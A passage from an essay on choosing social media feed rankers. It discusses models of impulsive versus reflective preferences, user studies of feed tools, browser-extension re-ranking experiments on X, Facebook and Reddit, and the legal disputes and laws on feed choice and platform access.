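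In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wanted to read, and the second covers those she read only because she couldn't stop. She doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative. The invented example below sets W at 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to stop | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
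| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop, with better posts | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Much harder to stop | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle three rows, the platform sees the same increase from five posts to six, but the user is worse off in one case and better off in the other two. With the last feed, a visit would last eight posts and leave her 0.5 worse off, so she stays away. A platform that kept making its feed harder to leave would see her visits get longer until she suddenly quit.

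As the fourth feed shows, posts that are hard to stop reading can also be good, so a reader shouldn't necessarily look for the ranker that tempts her least.

Independent rankers don't automatically do better than platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plugin built with good intentions would have to favour engaging posts if its only data were the user's behaviour. Someone who leaves Discover for an independent custom feed that learns from her clicks may not get a ranking closer to what she wants on reflection.

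Her choice of feed could supply the missing information. The model doesn't include this choice, but it's easy to add. If she has tried the second and fourth feeds often enough to know how visits usually turn out, her reflective self will pick the fourth before she opens the app, which distinguishes two feeds that look identical by length of visit. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that if more people turn on optional break reminders as a platform raises engagement, the platform is probably raising it at users' expense.

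### When the choice holds

A choice acts as a commitment if it makes it harder for a person to act differently later. Choosing a ranking algorithm is often only a weak commitment. On Bluesky, for example, a reader can choose a calm feed and still have a more tempting one pinned next to it.

Suppose she picks the original feed in the table, which has a benefit of 2.5, but also keeps the tempting last feed pinned. On half her visits, she swipes over to it after finishing the original. She then reads an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts there, and each reduces her benefit by 1. Her average loss per visit is therefore 2, which leaves a benefit of 0.5. If she unpins the tempting feed and has to search for it, she might open it on one visit in ten. Her average loss would then be 0.4, which would leave a benefit of 2.1.

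Unpinning is therefore a stronger commitment than pinning, though it takes only a moment. She could go further if the app let her delay any change of feed until the next morning. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, breaks work similarly because they give the reflective self a chance to leave, while autoplay removes that chance. None of this stops a friend from sending her a post from the feed she is avoiding.

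Even a weak commitment to a feed has some effect, because the inertia that keeps most people on a default feed can also keep them on one they chose. A strong commitment can become a problem when a person's needs change. For example, someone who has locked herself out of local news for a month will want it back if the river floods.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter showed people with what those people said they wanted. They published the final version of the study in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 US users' engagement-ranked feeds, covering the screen so that participants couldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed.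 Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
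| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose. Supporters of choice worry about a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. This gap appeared in political tweets, but even there it was modest.

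Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, breaking ties at random. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of both feeds. Readers' views of the two sides also did not differ significantly between the feeds.

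The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Polite tweets from political opponents may have been rare, so people could have rejected the other side's tweets for their tone. Democrats made up 56 percent of the sample, compared with 43 percent in a 2020 survey of Twitter users. Rating a tweet just after reading it is also a fairly quick reaction, perhaps closer to liking a tweet than to choosing a ranker for the next year.

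### Writing the wish down

Two research tools let Bluesky users state their wishes more directly. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) tested one that builds a feed from a written description, such as a request for quantum computing research and European politics without outrage. A language model suggests sources and turns the description into lists of what to include and what to limit, which the user can edit. The model then scores every candidate post from 0 to 10 and removes those that score 0. The user also chooses how to balance relevance, recency and popularity. The popularity score counts a repost as three likes and a reply as two, so if users give popularity much weight, other people's impulses again influence what they see.

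Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Four put a lot of work into their feeds and felt it was worth it. Five were happy with their first feed after making few changes. The other six expected more from their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. When annotators checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions, they judged 70 percent relevant and thought 7 percent should have been excluded.

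Several participants liked having a separate place to say what they wanted. One enjoyed liking and replying to posts without worrying about what an algorithm would learn from it. Another followed some academics out of politeness, and a normal feed treats those follows as interest. But participants also had trouble describing what they wanted. One couldn't describe their own sense of humour. Another wanted more control but also wanted to stay lazy, as most social media users probably do.

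Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, describe Pilot, which gives users controls inside the feed. A user can click on an author or a highlighted word in a post to hide such posts or change their priority:

priority = weight − log(2 + age in hours)

The right weight is hard to guess. If the logarithm is natural, a weight of 1 keeps a post above a brand-new unweighted post until it is about three and a half hours old, and a weight of 4 does so until it is four and a half days old. Two of the seven people who tried Pilot had difficulty working out how much to change the weights. One of them and another participant tried very high numbers, such as 50 and 10,000, to see what would happen.

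All seven said they felt more in control, but each used the tool in a single session of about an hour, and the study didn't test whether they were happier with their feeds later. One participant said she often uses social media to relax and wouldn't want to deal with controls then.

Pilot also made some participants think harder about what belonged in their feeds. If people partly work out what they want while building a feed, their choices reflect that process as well as the wishes they started with. This isn't necessarily a problem, since people often find out what they think by having to decide, but a tool's questions can influence what they choose. A tool that asks for keywords may lead someone to think of her interests as topics when she mostly wants a kinder tone.

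### How far to trust the choice

People may choose a feed to impress others. On Bluesky, likes for feeds are public but pins are not, so a pin is better evidence of what someone wants. Even a private choice may be misleading, though, because people also judge themselves. One participant in the Bonsai study wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when people living through the conflict couldn't tune it out. That discomfort might lead someone to build a feed they think they should want instead of the one they do want. It might also express a sincere second-order desire to remain a person who cares.

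What people read doesn't show whether they chose a feed sincerely or for appearances. Someone who pins a serious news feed and never opens it may have wanted to look serious, or may have meant to read it and been too tired every evening. A private commitment reveals more, because someone who locks herself out of a more tempting feed without telling anyone has little to gain unless she wants to avoid it.

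Readers may also misjudge what an algorithm will show them. One Bonsai participant asked for posts by local people and by accounts that their friends followed. The system couldn't look up either, and the participant found a feed full of strangers overwhelming. The same person later made a feed about print media and zines and enjoyed it more. This is a good reason to let people try several feeds and change their minds. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users only need to know how an average visit turns out, but they should probably judge a feed the next morning rather than while they are still reading it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing it with the time they did spend. They add that a platform shouldn't simply try to minimize regret about time spent, because people who never visit have no such regret.

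It is harder to know what to do when the algorithm changes what a person wants as well as whom she follows. The paper that presents the model of inconsistent preferences assumes that tastes stay fixed and lists habit formation as a possible extension. Suppose that after a year of an outrage feed, a reader wants more outrage and is glad that she does. By Frankfurt's standard, her desires now agree. She sincerely chooses to keep the feed, but the feed helped create the desire behind that choice.

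One reply is that friends, schools and newspapers change people too. Someone who comes to love jazz through a music feed has no complaint. The test may be whether she would approve of how she came to want something if she understood the process. I think this reply works for jazz but is much less reassuring when a feed gives her a taste for outrage, because she would judge the process with the tastes it gave her.

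A reflective wish can also be partisan. One Bonsai participant asked for neutral, trustworthy sources, then added that a little liberal bias was fine but conservative outlets were not. The wish is still their own. Frankfurt doesn't require second-order volitions to be moral, so the choice can be good evidence of what someone wants even if satisfying that want would be bad for other people.

Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to break ties in favour of less hostile tweets. The resulting feed contained much less hostility toward opponents and didn't increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Ties are common when the only answers are yes, no and indifferent. If a reader says yes to 14 of 20 tweets and the feed shows ten, the rule for ties decides which of the 14 she sees. She didn't choose that rule and might have preferred a different one.

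### One person at different times

Kleinberg and colleagues measure benefit by what a person wants on reflection. This seems right for potato chips, which people may eat on impulse and later regret, but it is less obviously right when the person knows less on reflection than in the moment.

Suppose a reader filters out all politics on Sunday because it makes her anxious. On Thursday she hears that the council is about to vote on the town's water supply, and she is angry and wants to read everything about it. Her anger may be the kind of impulse she was trying to avoid, or it may be a sensible response to news she didn't have on Sunday. If the filter stays on until next week, she is held to Sunday's wish and misses the vote. If she can remove it with one tap, she can act on Thursday's wish, but also on any later impulse to read about politics at midnight. A one-day delay would be a compromise,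 but it would still favor one wish over the other, and how long it should last depends on how much weight each deserves.

A person's values may change in the years after she sets up a feed. A reader might choose a feed that hides arguments against her religion, to help her stay in it. Two years later she has doubts and wants to read those arguments, but the feed still hides them. Keeping the filter goes against what she wants now, but she set it up for times when she had doubts, so removing it as soon as she wavers would defeat its purpose. The app could prompt her every six months to keep or remove the filter, but reading the filtered feed in the meantime may have influenced her answer.

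## Re-ranking feeds without the platform's consent

Bluesky lets outsiders rank its posts, but Facebook, X and Reddit mostly don't. A reader who wants a different ranking on those platforms can install a re-ranker, software that reorders the feed after the platform has delivered it. A re-ranker is usually a browser extension and works much like an ad blocker. It doesn't need the platform's consent, but the platform can try to block the extension, close the user's account or sue the maker.

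### How an extension reorders a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of about 35 posts from X's servers and displays them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide for researchers, explains how a browser extension can intercept the batch before it reaches the page. The extension replaces the browser function that the page uses to request data. It scores each post, using anything from a keyword match to a large language model, then reorders the posts and may also remove some or add others. It then passes the new list to the page, which displays it as if it had come straight from X.

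When Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked feeds on X, scoring delayed the first batch of posts by about three seconds, but only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned the delay afterwards. Later batches load in the background while the person reads. A small model can run inside the browser, so the posts never leave the reader's computer. A large language model usually needs an outside server, and whoever runs that server can see the reader's feed.

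An extension can easily move posts down, but moving them up is harder because it has only the posts that the platform sent. Suppose X ranks the reporter's thread about the water supply 60th for a certain reader. An extension that favours local news won't find it in the first batch of 35 posts. It could request a second batch, as if the reader had scrolled down, and move the thread to the top. If X ranked the thread 3,000th, the extension would have to get it some other way, perhaps by monitoring the reporter's account, and platforms may charge a lot for that access. X's weights therefore determine most of what the extension can choose from.

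The re-ranker can also change which posts X sends. If it pushes angry posts down, the reader will probably reply to fewer of them, and X's algorithm may then select fewer for her. She may welcome this, but researchers will find it harder to tell which of the two algorithms caused an effect.

Re-ranking a feed without the platform's consent hardly works on phones. Social media apps often accept data only over a connection secured with the company's own certificate, which stops other software from altering the posts before they reach the app. Modifying the app itself may break the platform's terms of service. A developer could build a separate app that opens the platform's mobile website and reorders posts there, but Apple might refuse to distribute it.

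Extensions can also break when a platform changes how its pages request or receive data. Piccardi and colleagues found that these methods often stay the same for long periods, but platforms can change them without warning, so somebody has to keep checking that the extension still works.

### Hostile posts on X

In the summer of 2024, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used an extension to test whether hostile political posts increase affective polarization, which is hostility toward people in the other party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. *Science* published the results as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives detailed figures.

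The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence, opposition to working with the other party, and biased treatment of politically awkward facts. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. They made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

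After three days with their normal feeds, participants spent a week in one of two experiments. In the first, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the second, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. The researchers didn't remove any posts. Chenyan Jia, a member of the team, told Northeastern University that they were wary of concerns about censorship.

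The table compares each treated group with its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on scales from 0 to 100, and the brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
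| Anger while reading | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Two degrees is a small change, but Piccardi and colleagues estimate that average feelings toward the other party in the US take about three years to change that much. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly.

Adding 23 percent more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91 percent of them. If the effect depended only on the number of posts, removing them should have had about four times as large an effect. The added posts may have been more powerful because they matched the participant's politics. But the confidence intervals are so wide that the true effects could differ greatly in size.

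The researchers found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, and concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. That conclusion seems too confident, because participants whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group. If that difference is real, it is a drop of about 16 percent, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

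The experiment also tested only one week of treatment, during an election campaign, among partisans who saw a lot of political content. It doesn't show whether the warmer feelings would last.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray, ran for much longer and tested five rankers. The organizers chose three from designs that researchers submitted to a competition and added two of their own. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* on 9,386 people who used the extension on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

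The table shows each ranker's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
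| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that don't fit the usual image of either party | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both average Republicans and average Democrats should value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

The second ranker in the table, which uses the same family of classifiers as MySky, scores each post with a formula:

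score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here, persuasion seems to cover rhetorical qualities such as moral outrage and scapegoating. Suppose a furious but well-argued post about a polluted river scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity. Its total is 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.30. A mild post that scores 0.35 for bridging and 0 for the other two would rank above it. The first ranker in the table would rank the furious post higher.

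Diverse Approval relied on a language model's predictions of what average members of each party would find valuable, interesting and engaging. The researchers didn't systematically check these predictions, so predicted approval doesn't mean that any actual Republicans or Democrats approved.

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but Piccardi's team measured only warmth toward the other party. Part of the narrowing in the Challenge came from people feeling cooler toward their own party.

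The overall result was significant at the 5 percent level, but the researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If those outcomes were independent and the rankers had no real effects, at least one would still pass that test about 40 percent of the time. The estimates for all five rankers point in the same direction, but they share a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Together with Piccardi's result, that agreement makes a small real effect fairly likely. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Add News was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it didn't measurably do so.

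The true effect of these rankers might be larger than the study suggests, because the extension couldn't re-rank feeds on participants' phones. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop computer, so up to 70 percent of a participant's use could have been on feeds the extension didn't change.

People with the new rankers spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking wasn't maximizing time on the platform, so a less divisive feed doesn't necessarily reduce how long people stay.

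However, users had slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Scores on an index of good experiences, such as learning something useful or making a meaningful connection, fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which lowered scores by 0.068 and 0.064. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be unpleasant to read, and that some of the political posts Challenging Stereotypes replaced may have mattered to people.

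### Who would choose one of these rankers?

Neither experiment shows who would choose a less hostile feed, because researchers assigned the rankers and participants didn't know which one they had. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization but also made people's experiences worse. A reader who could choose might well remove it after a week, even though her neighbours would have benefited from her keeping it. The second ranker in the table looks more promising, since it reduced polarization by nearly as much without significantly worsening people's experiences.

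The Challenge gives some idea of how hard it is to get people to install a re-ranker. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, mostly on recruitment. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and more than 40% of them removed it within a week. Everyone kept the platform's own ranking for at least the first two weeks, so these people can't have been rejecting the new rankers. Many may have been confused about when they would be paid, according to Stray and colleagues. People who joined for the money are also a poor guide to who would install a re-ranker to get a different feed.

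A better test would offer people several rankers and record which they keep. The tools for such a test exist. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team has released its code so others can build their own rankers. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

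### Unfollow Everything

Louis Barclay, a British developer, made an extension called Unfollow Everything that emptied a user's Facebook feed. Facebook users can unfollow a friend, which hides that friend's posts from their feed, and remain friends. Doing this by hand for hundreds of friends, groups and pages takes a long time, so the extension did it automatically. Users could leave the feed empty or, as Engadget's *Researcher's 'unfollow everything' lawsuit against Meta gets dismissed* describes, follow a few people again and see only their posts.

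Unfollow Everything changed the user's settings instead of re-ranking posts. The advantage was that Facebook stores those settings with the account, so the feed should have been empty on the user's phone too.

In 2021 Facebook sent Barclay a letter demanding that he stop, and permanently closed his Facebook and Instagram accounts. He withdrew the extension.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0 and asked a court in advance whether he could. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed the suit for him on May 1, 2024, according to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms*.

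Zuckerman relied on section 230(c)(2)(B) of title 47 of the US Code. It protects providers and users of online services from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to material that a provider or user considers objectionable. He argued that the extension would be such a means, so Meta couldn't hold him liable for offering it. Meta could still change its site to break the extension, as Techdirt's *Judge To Zuckerman* points out, but it couldn't threaten him with a lawsuit.

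The statute lists obscene, violent and harassing material, among other things, followed by material that is "otherwise objectionable", and it is unclear how much that last phrase covers. For example, a user might unfollow a relative only because she posts too many holiday photographs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supports a broad reading. Its *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024) argues that Congress meant to protect tools that give users more control. In an article about the brief, EFF quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute and expected new technology to help people "tailor what we see to our own tastes."

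In *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*, law professor Eric Goldman argues that Zuckerman was trying to use a legal defence offensively and, in effect, create a right of access to Facebook. This use of the statute would also override claims that section 230 normally does not affect, such as trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here Facebook's computers). The objection about access is weaker if Meta could still have blocked the extension by technical means, because Zuckerman would then have won protection from lawsuits but no guaranteed access.

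The court never reached that question. Meta argued that nobody could judge a tool that didn't exist yet, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley granted its motion to dismiss the case on November 22, 2024. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman can sue again. Ramya Krishnan, who argued the case for him, said she was disappointed that the court thought he had to code the tool first, according to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*. The Knight Institute now lists the case as concluded.

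Whether a tool is legal could depend on its details. Unfollow Everything 2.0 would also share users' data for research on well-being, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool*. A law that protects tools for restricting access to material doesn't obviously protect a tool for collecting data. But under the ruling, developers have to build a tool, and possibly risk a lawsuit by releasing it, before they can find out whether it is legal.

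### Other legal risks

The most immediate risk comes from the terms of service that people accept when they open an account. A platform can close the account of anyone who breaks them, as Facebook did with Barclay, and can also sue. These terms often restrict automated data collection. A developer can reasonably argue that an extension collects nothing if it reorders posts entirely within the browser, but the argument is weaker if the extension sends every post to a server for scoring.

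The second risk is computer-access law. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In Facebook's suit against Power Ventures, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that users' permission wasn't enough once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stop. The ruling may not apply to re-rankers, because Power Ventures connected to Facebook from its own computers. A re-ranker can instead run as an extension in the user's browser, where it arguably just changes how she views a feed she is allowed to open.

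Copyright is a third risk. The German publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, the maker of Adblock Plus, arguing that the ad blocker made unauthorized changes to a computer program, the code of its web pages. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware* explains that a lower court rejected the claim because the blocker changed only how the page was temporarily displayed and the user had decided to install it. In July 2025, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back for further examination. If Axel Springer wins, re-rankers could face similar claims in Germany, since they also change how a page is displayed.

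### Should a platform be able to refuse?

Platforms have good reasons to be wary of extensions. To reorder a feed, an extension needs permission to read and change the page. A malicious extension could use the same permission to read private messages or post in the user's name. Most users can't check what an extension does, and a harmless one can turn harmful after an update or a sale.

Extensions also raise the privacy problem that Keller illustrated with the example of her cousin. The Challenge collected 196 million items that participants saw, and some of the Facebook posts were presumably meant only for friends. In Piccardi's second experiment, posts from one participant's feed appeared in other people's feeds, and the guide to re-ranking warns that this technique could expose private material. An ethics board approved the Challenge, but ordinary extensions have no such oversight.

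Platforms also want to prevent scraping, the large-scale automated copying of data. Some of the Challenge's rankers needed scraped posts because the platforms hadn't sent suitable ones. To a platform, a researcher collecting news posts may look much like a company copying profiles to sell.

Supporters of adversarial interoperability (connecting to a service without its permission) reply that these concerns are reasons to punish misuse, and that a platform shouldn't decide which tools its users may have. A company that earns money from attention has an interest in blocking any tool that reduces scrolling, even a safe one. A privacy law could forbid both the platform and the toolmaker from misusing a friend's posts. Some of the concerns also have technical answers. For example, an extension that scores posts on the reader's own computer doesn't have to send her friends' posts to anyone.

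Supporters can also point to browsers, which block pop-ups and trackers against advertisers' wishes. Isaac Brickman, who wrote the *Taxonomy* for a research group that Zuckerman directs, calls such software a "loyal client" because it puts the user's wishes first. He adds that Apple made its office programs work with Microsoft's files despite Microsoft's resistance, and that Facebook won people over from MySpace partly by letting them keep exchanging messages with friends there. This history makes Facebook's later objections to outside tools a little awkward, but they could still be right, since today's platforms probably hold far more private data than the young Facebook did.

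A tool that serves its user can harm other people. Brickman's examples include Reports+, which lets people see who has blocked them on social media, and Grayjay, which combines videos and other posts from several platforms without their creators' consent. People may block someone for their own safety, and creators may lose advertising income when viewers watch elsewhere. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure therefore favours legal protection for toolmakers and better access to platforms' data, but not a right for every tool to connect to every platform.

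## Laws that require feed choice or open access

A browser extension that reorders feeds works only as long as the platform tolerates it. Legislators have tried to make platforms cooperate in three ways. Some laws require a platform to offer another ranking of its own that users can switch to. Others change the default feed for one group, usually children. A few laws and bills would require platforms to give outside services access. Only these access laws allow for middleware, because under the others the platform still does all the ranking.

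### A second ranking from the same company

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their rankings. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time, with a control in the part of the app where the ranked posts appear. Article 38 applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires each of their recommender systems to have an option that doesn't use profiling.

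Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. These designs are often called dark patterns. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), that term appears in the act's preamble but not in Article 25.

The act doesn't specify how the alternative should rank posts, or require it to be any good.

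### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had chronological feeds when the Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025. But these feeds were hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when a user closed the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom and other European groups had complained to Ireland's regulator that April (Golunova 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom went to the Amsterdam District Court. It used a fast procedure for provisional orders because a Dutch election was approaching.

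On October 2, the court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for users in the Netherlands. Meta had to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved around the app or reopened it. It also had to make the option without profiling easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page on Android, and in the Reels video sections of both services. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million.

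The court found that resetting the choice broke Article 25 as well as Article 27. Users have to do something to get the chronological feed, so they have probably thought about it, whereas opening another section of the app isn't a decision to switch back. People who have to repeat the choice every time they open the app get tired and give up, which the court called choice fatigue. The court in effect protected a considered choice from this fatigue, which resembles the argument that a person's choice of algorithm deserves more weight than her clicks.

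Meta first told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, according to Fabbri. It then asked for time until the end of January, because the work affected the core of both services and required testing, as well as approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until December 31. That was probably a realistic deadline, but it meant the changes came too late for the election that had made the case urgent.

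Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, except for about 4 percent of users, who had to wait until mid-March while it fixed bugs. If every day from January 1 to March 15 counted as a failure to comply fully, the penalty would be €7.4 million (74 days at €100,000 per day), well above the original cap. Whether Meta owes anything is still in dispute.

On March 10, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and raised the cap on penalties from €5 million to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges thought the old cap, which Meta could reach in 50 days, was too weak an incentive for a company of its size. They rejected a complaint about the small arrow that opens the feed menu in Instagram's iPhone app, because most people know what such an arrow does.

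The appeal did not settle the most important legal question, whether Meta broke the DSA. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it did, one working day before the hearing according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), and said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. The appeal judges therefore ruled mainly on urgency and the penalty. CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* reports that Meta still maintains it complies with the DSA.

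Neither court ruled on the functions users lost by switching to the chronological feed. For example, DLA Piper mentions that people had to return to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages. Bits of Freedom complained about this but never asked for an order to fix it. This seems to me the biggest gap in the case, because a company could remember a user's choice and still drive her back by making the alternative inconvenient.

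By August 2026, Meta seemed to be complying with the whole order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). Checking this took months, because Meta often shows different groups of users different versions of the same screen. When a tester saw the old menu, it could have been an experiment, a bug or a breach.

Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law. In the meantime, the order protects only users in the Netherlands, although the DSA applies throughout the EU. The European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, hasn't officially interpreted what Article 27 requires of these controls.

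### A different default for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) prohibits social media companies from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, a feed counts as addictive if it selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device, whether or not anyone finds it hard to stop using. The law allows a chronological feed of posts from accounts that the user chose to follow.

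A law like this can restrict the kind of choice that middleware is meant to offer. Suppose a 16-year-old in New York wants to use MySky with the slider for constructive posts turned all the way up. Because MySky uses her likes, it probably counts as addictive under the law, and she would need a parent's permission to use it on a covered platform. The law applies the same rule to a 17-year-old as to a seven-year-old.

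Companies need to know who is under 18, so adults may have to prove their age to keep the feed they already have. New York's attorney general proposed rules on this in September 2025, and the act takes effect 180 days after she publishes the final rules.

California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. For now it covers only users the company knows to be minors, but from January 2027 companies will have to make a reasonable effort to determine users' ages. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop it. In September 2025, a federal appeals court mostly sided with California, blocking a rule on displaying the number of likes but not the restriction on feeds. The judges thought that whether a feed is protected speech depends on how it works, so a trade association couldn't argue the point for all its members. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own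 lawsuits in November 2025.

Other laws on minors' use of social media have had mixed results in court. NetChoice reported that in 2024 a federal judge found it was likely to win its constitutional challenge to a Utah law on minors' accounts, which also restricted autoplay and endless feeds. In June 2026, another appeals court upheld an Ohio law that limits minors' access to social media, according to Masnick and Gellis in *Netchoice stories*. Masnick thinks the judges fell for a moral panic. Neither case was mainly about ranking, so neither settles what will happen to the feed laws.

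### Access for outside services

Utah's House passed the Digital Choice Act by 64 votes to 1, according to Harvard's Ash Center, and it became law in March 2025. The Act requires social media companies to pass a user's data to other services if she asks. The data include her posts, her connections, and her comments on and reactions to other people's posts (Utah Code, *Utah Digital Choice Act*, 2025). With her permission, third parties can also read her posts and get a notice of each new one.

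The act requires companies to use a public protocol that is free of licence fees and patent restrictions. Bluesky's AT Protocol might qualify. Unlike the DSA's Article 38, the act has no minimum size, so it appears to cover small networks as well as Facebook.

The legislature amended the act before it had been tested. A substitute bill from March 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), would have repealed the act entirely. The amended version replaces the original on July 1, 2027.

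| | Original version | From July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's replies to a user's posts | Part of her data, unless private | Not listed as part of her data |
| What she can share | A common set of her data | All of it or a part she selects |
| A friend shares data that includes hers | Covered by a general rule on consent | Explicitly requires her consent |
| The company's internal interfaces | Rivals get an equivalent version | No such duty |
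| Data from other services | No explicit exemption from receiving it | No company has to accept it |

Sources disagree about whether Utah's Digital Choice Act is in force. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start date to July 2027. But the Utah code lists the original version as effective from July 1, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority governance in Utah Digital Choice Act (HB 418)* gives the same date for enforcement. The code is the better authority, so the original version is probably in force. Nobody appears to have challenged the act in court.

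The act is of limited use for middleware. It doesn't require companies to share their ranking systems or anything they have inferred about users, so a ranking provider of the kind Wolfram described would not receive the features it needs. It also doesn't require platforms to display posts in the provider's order, so the provider would need its own app.

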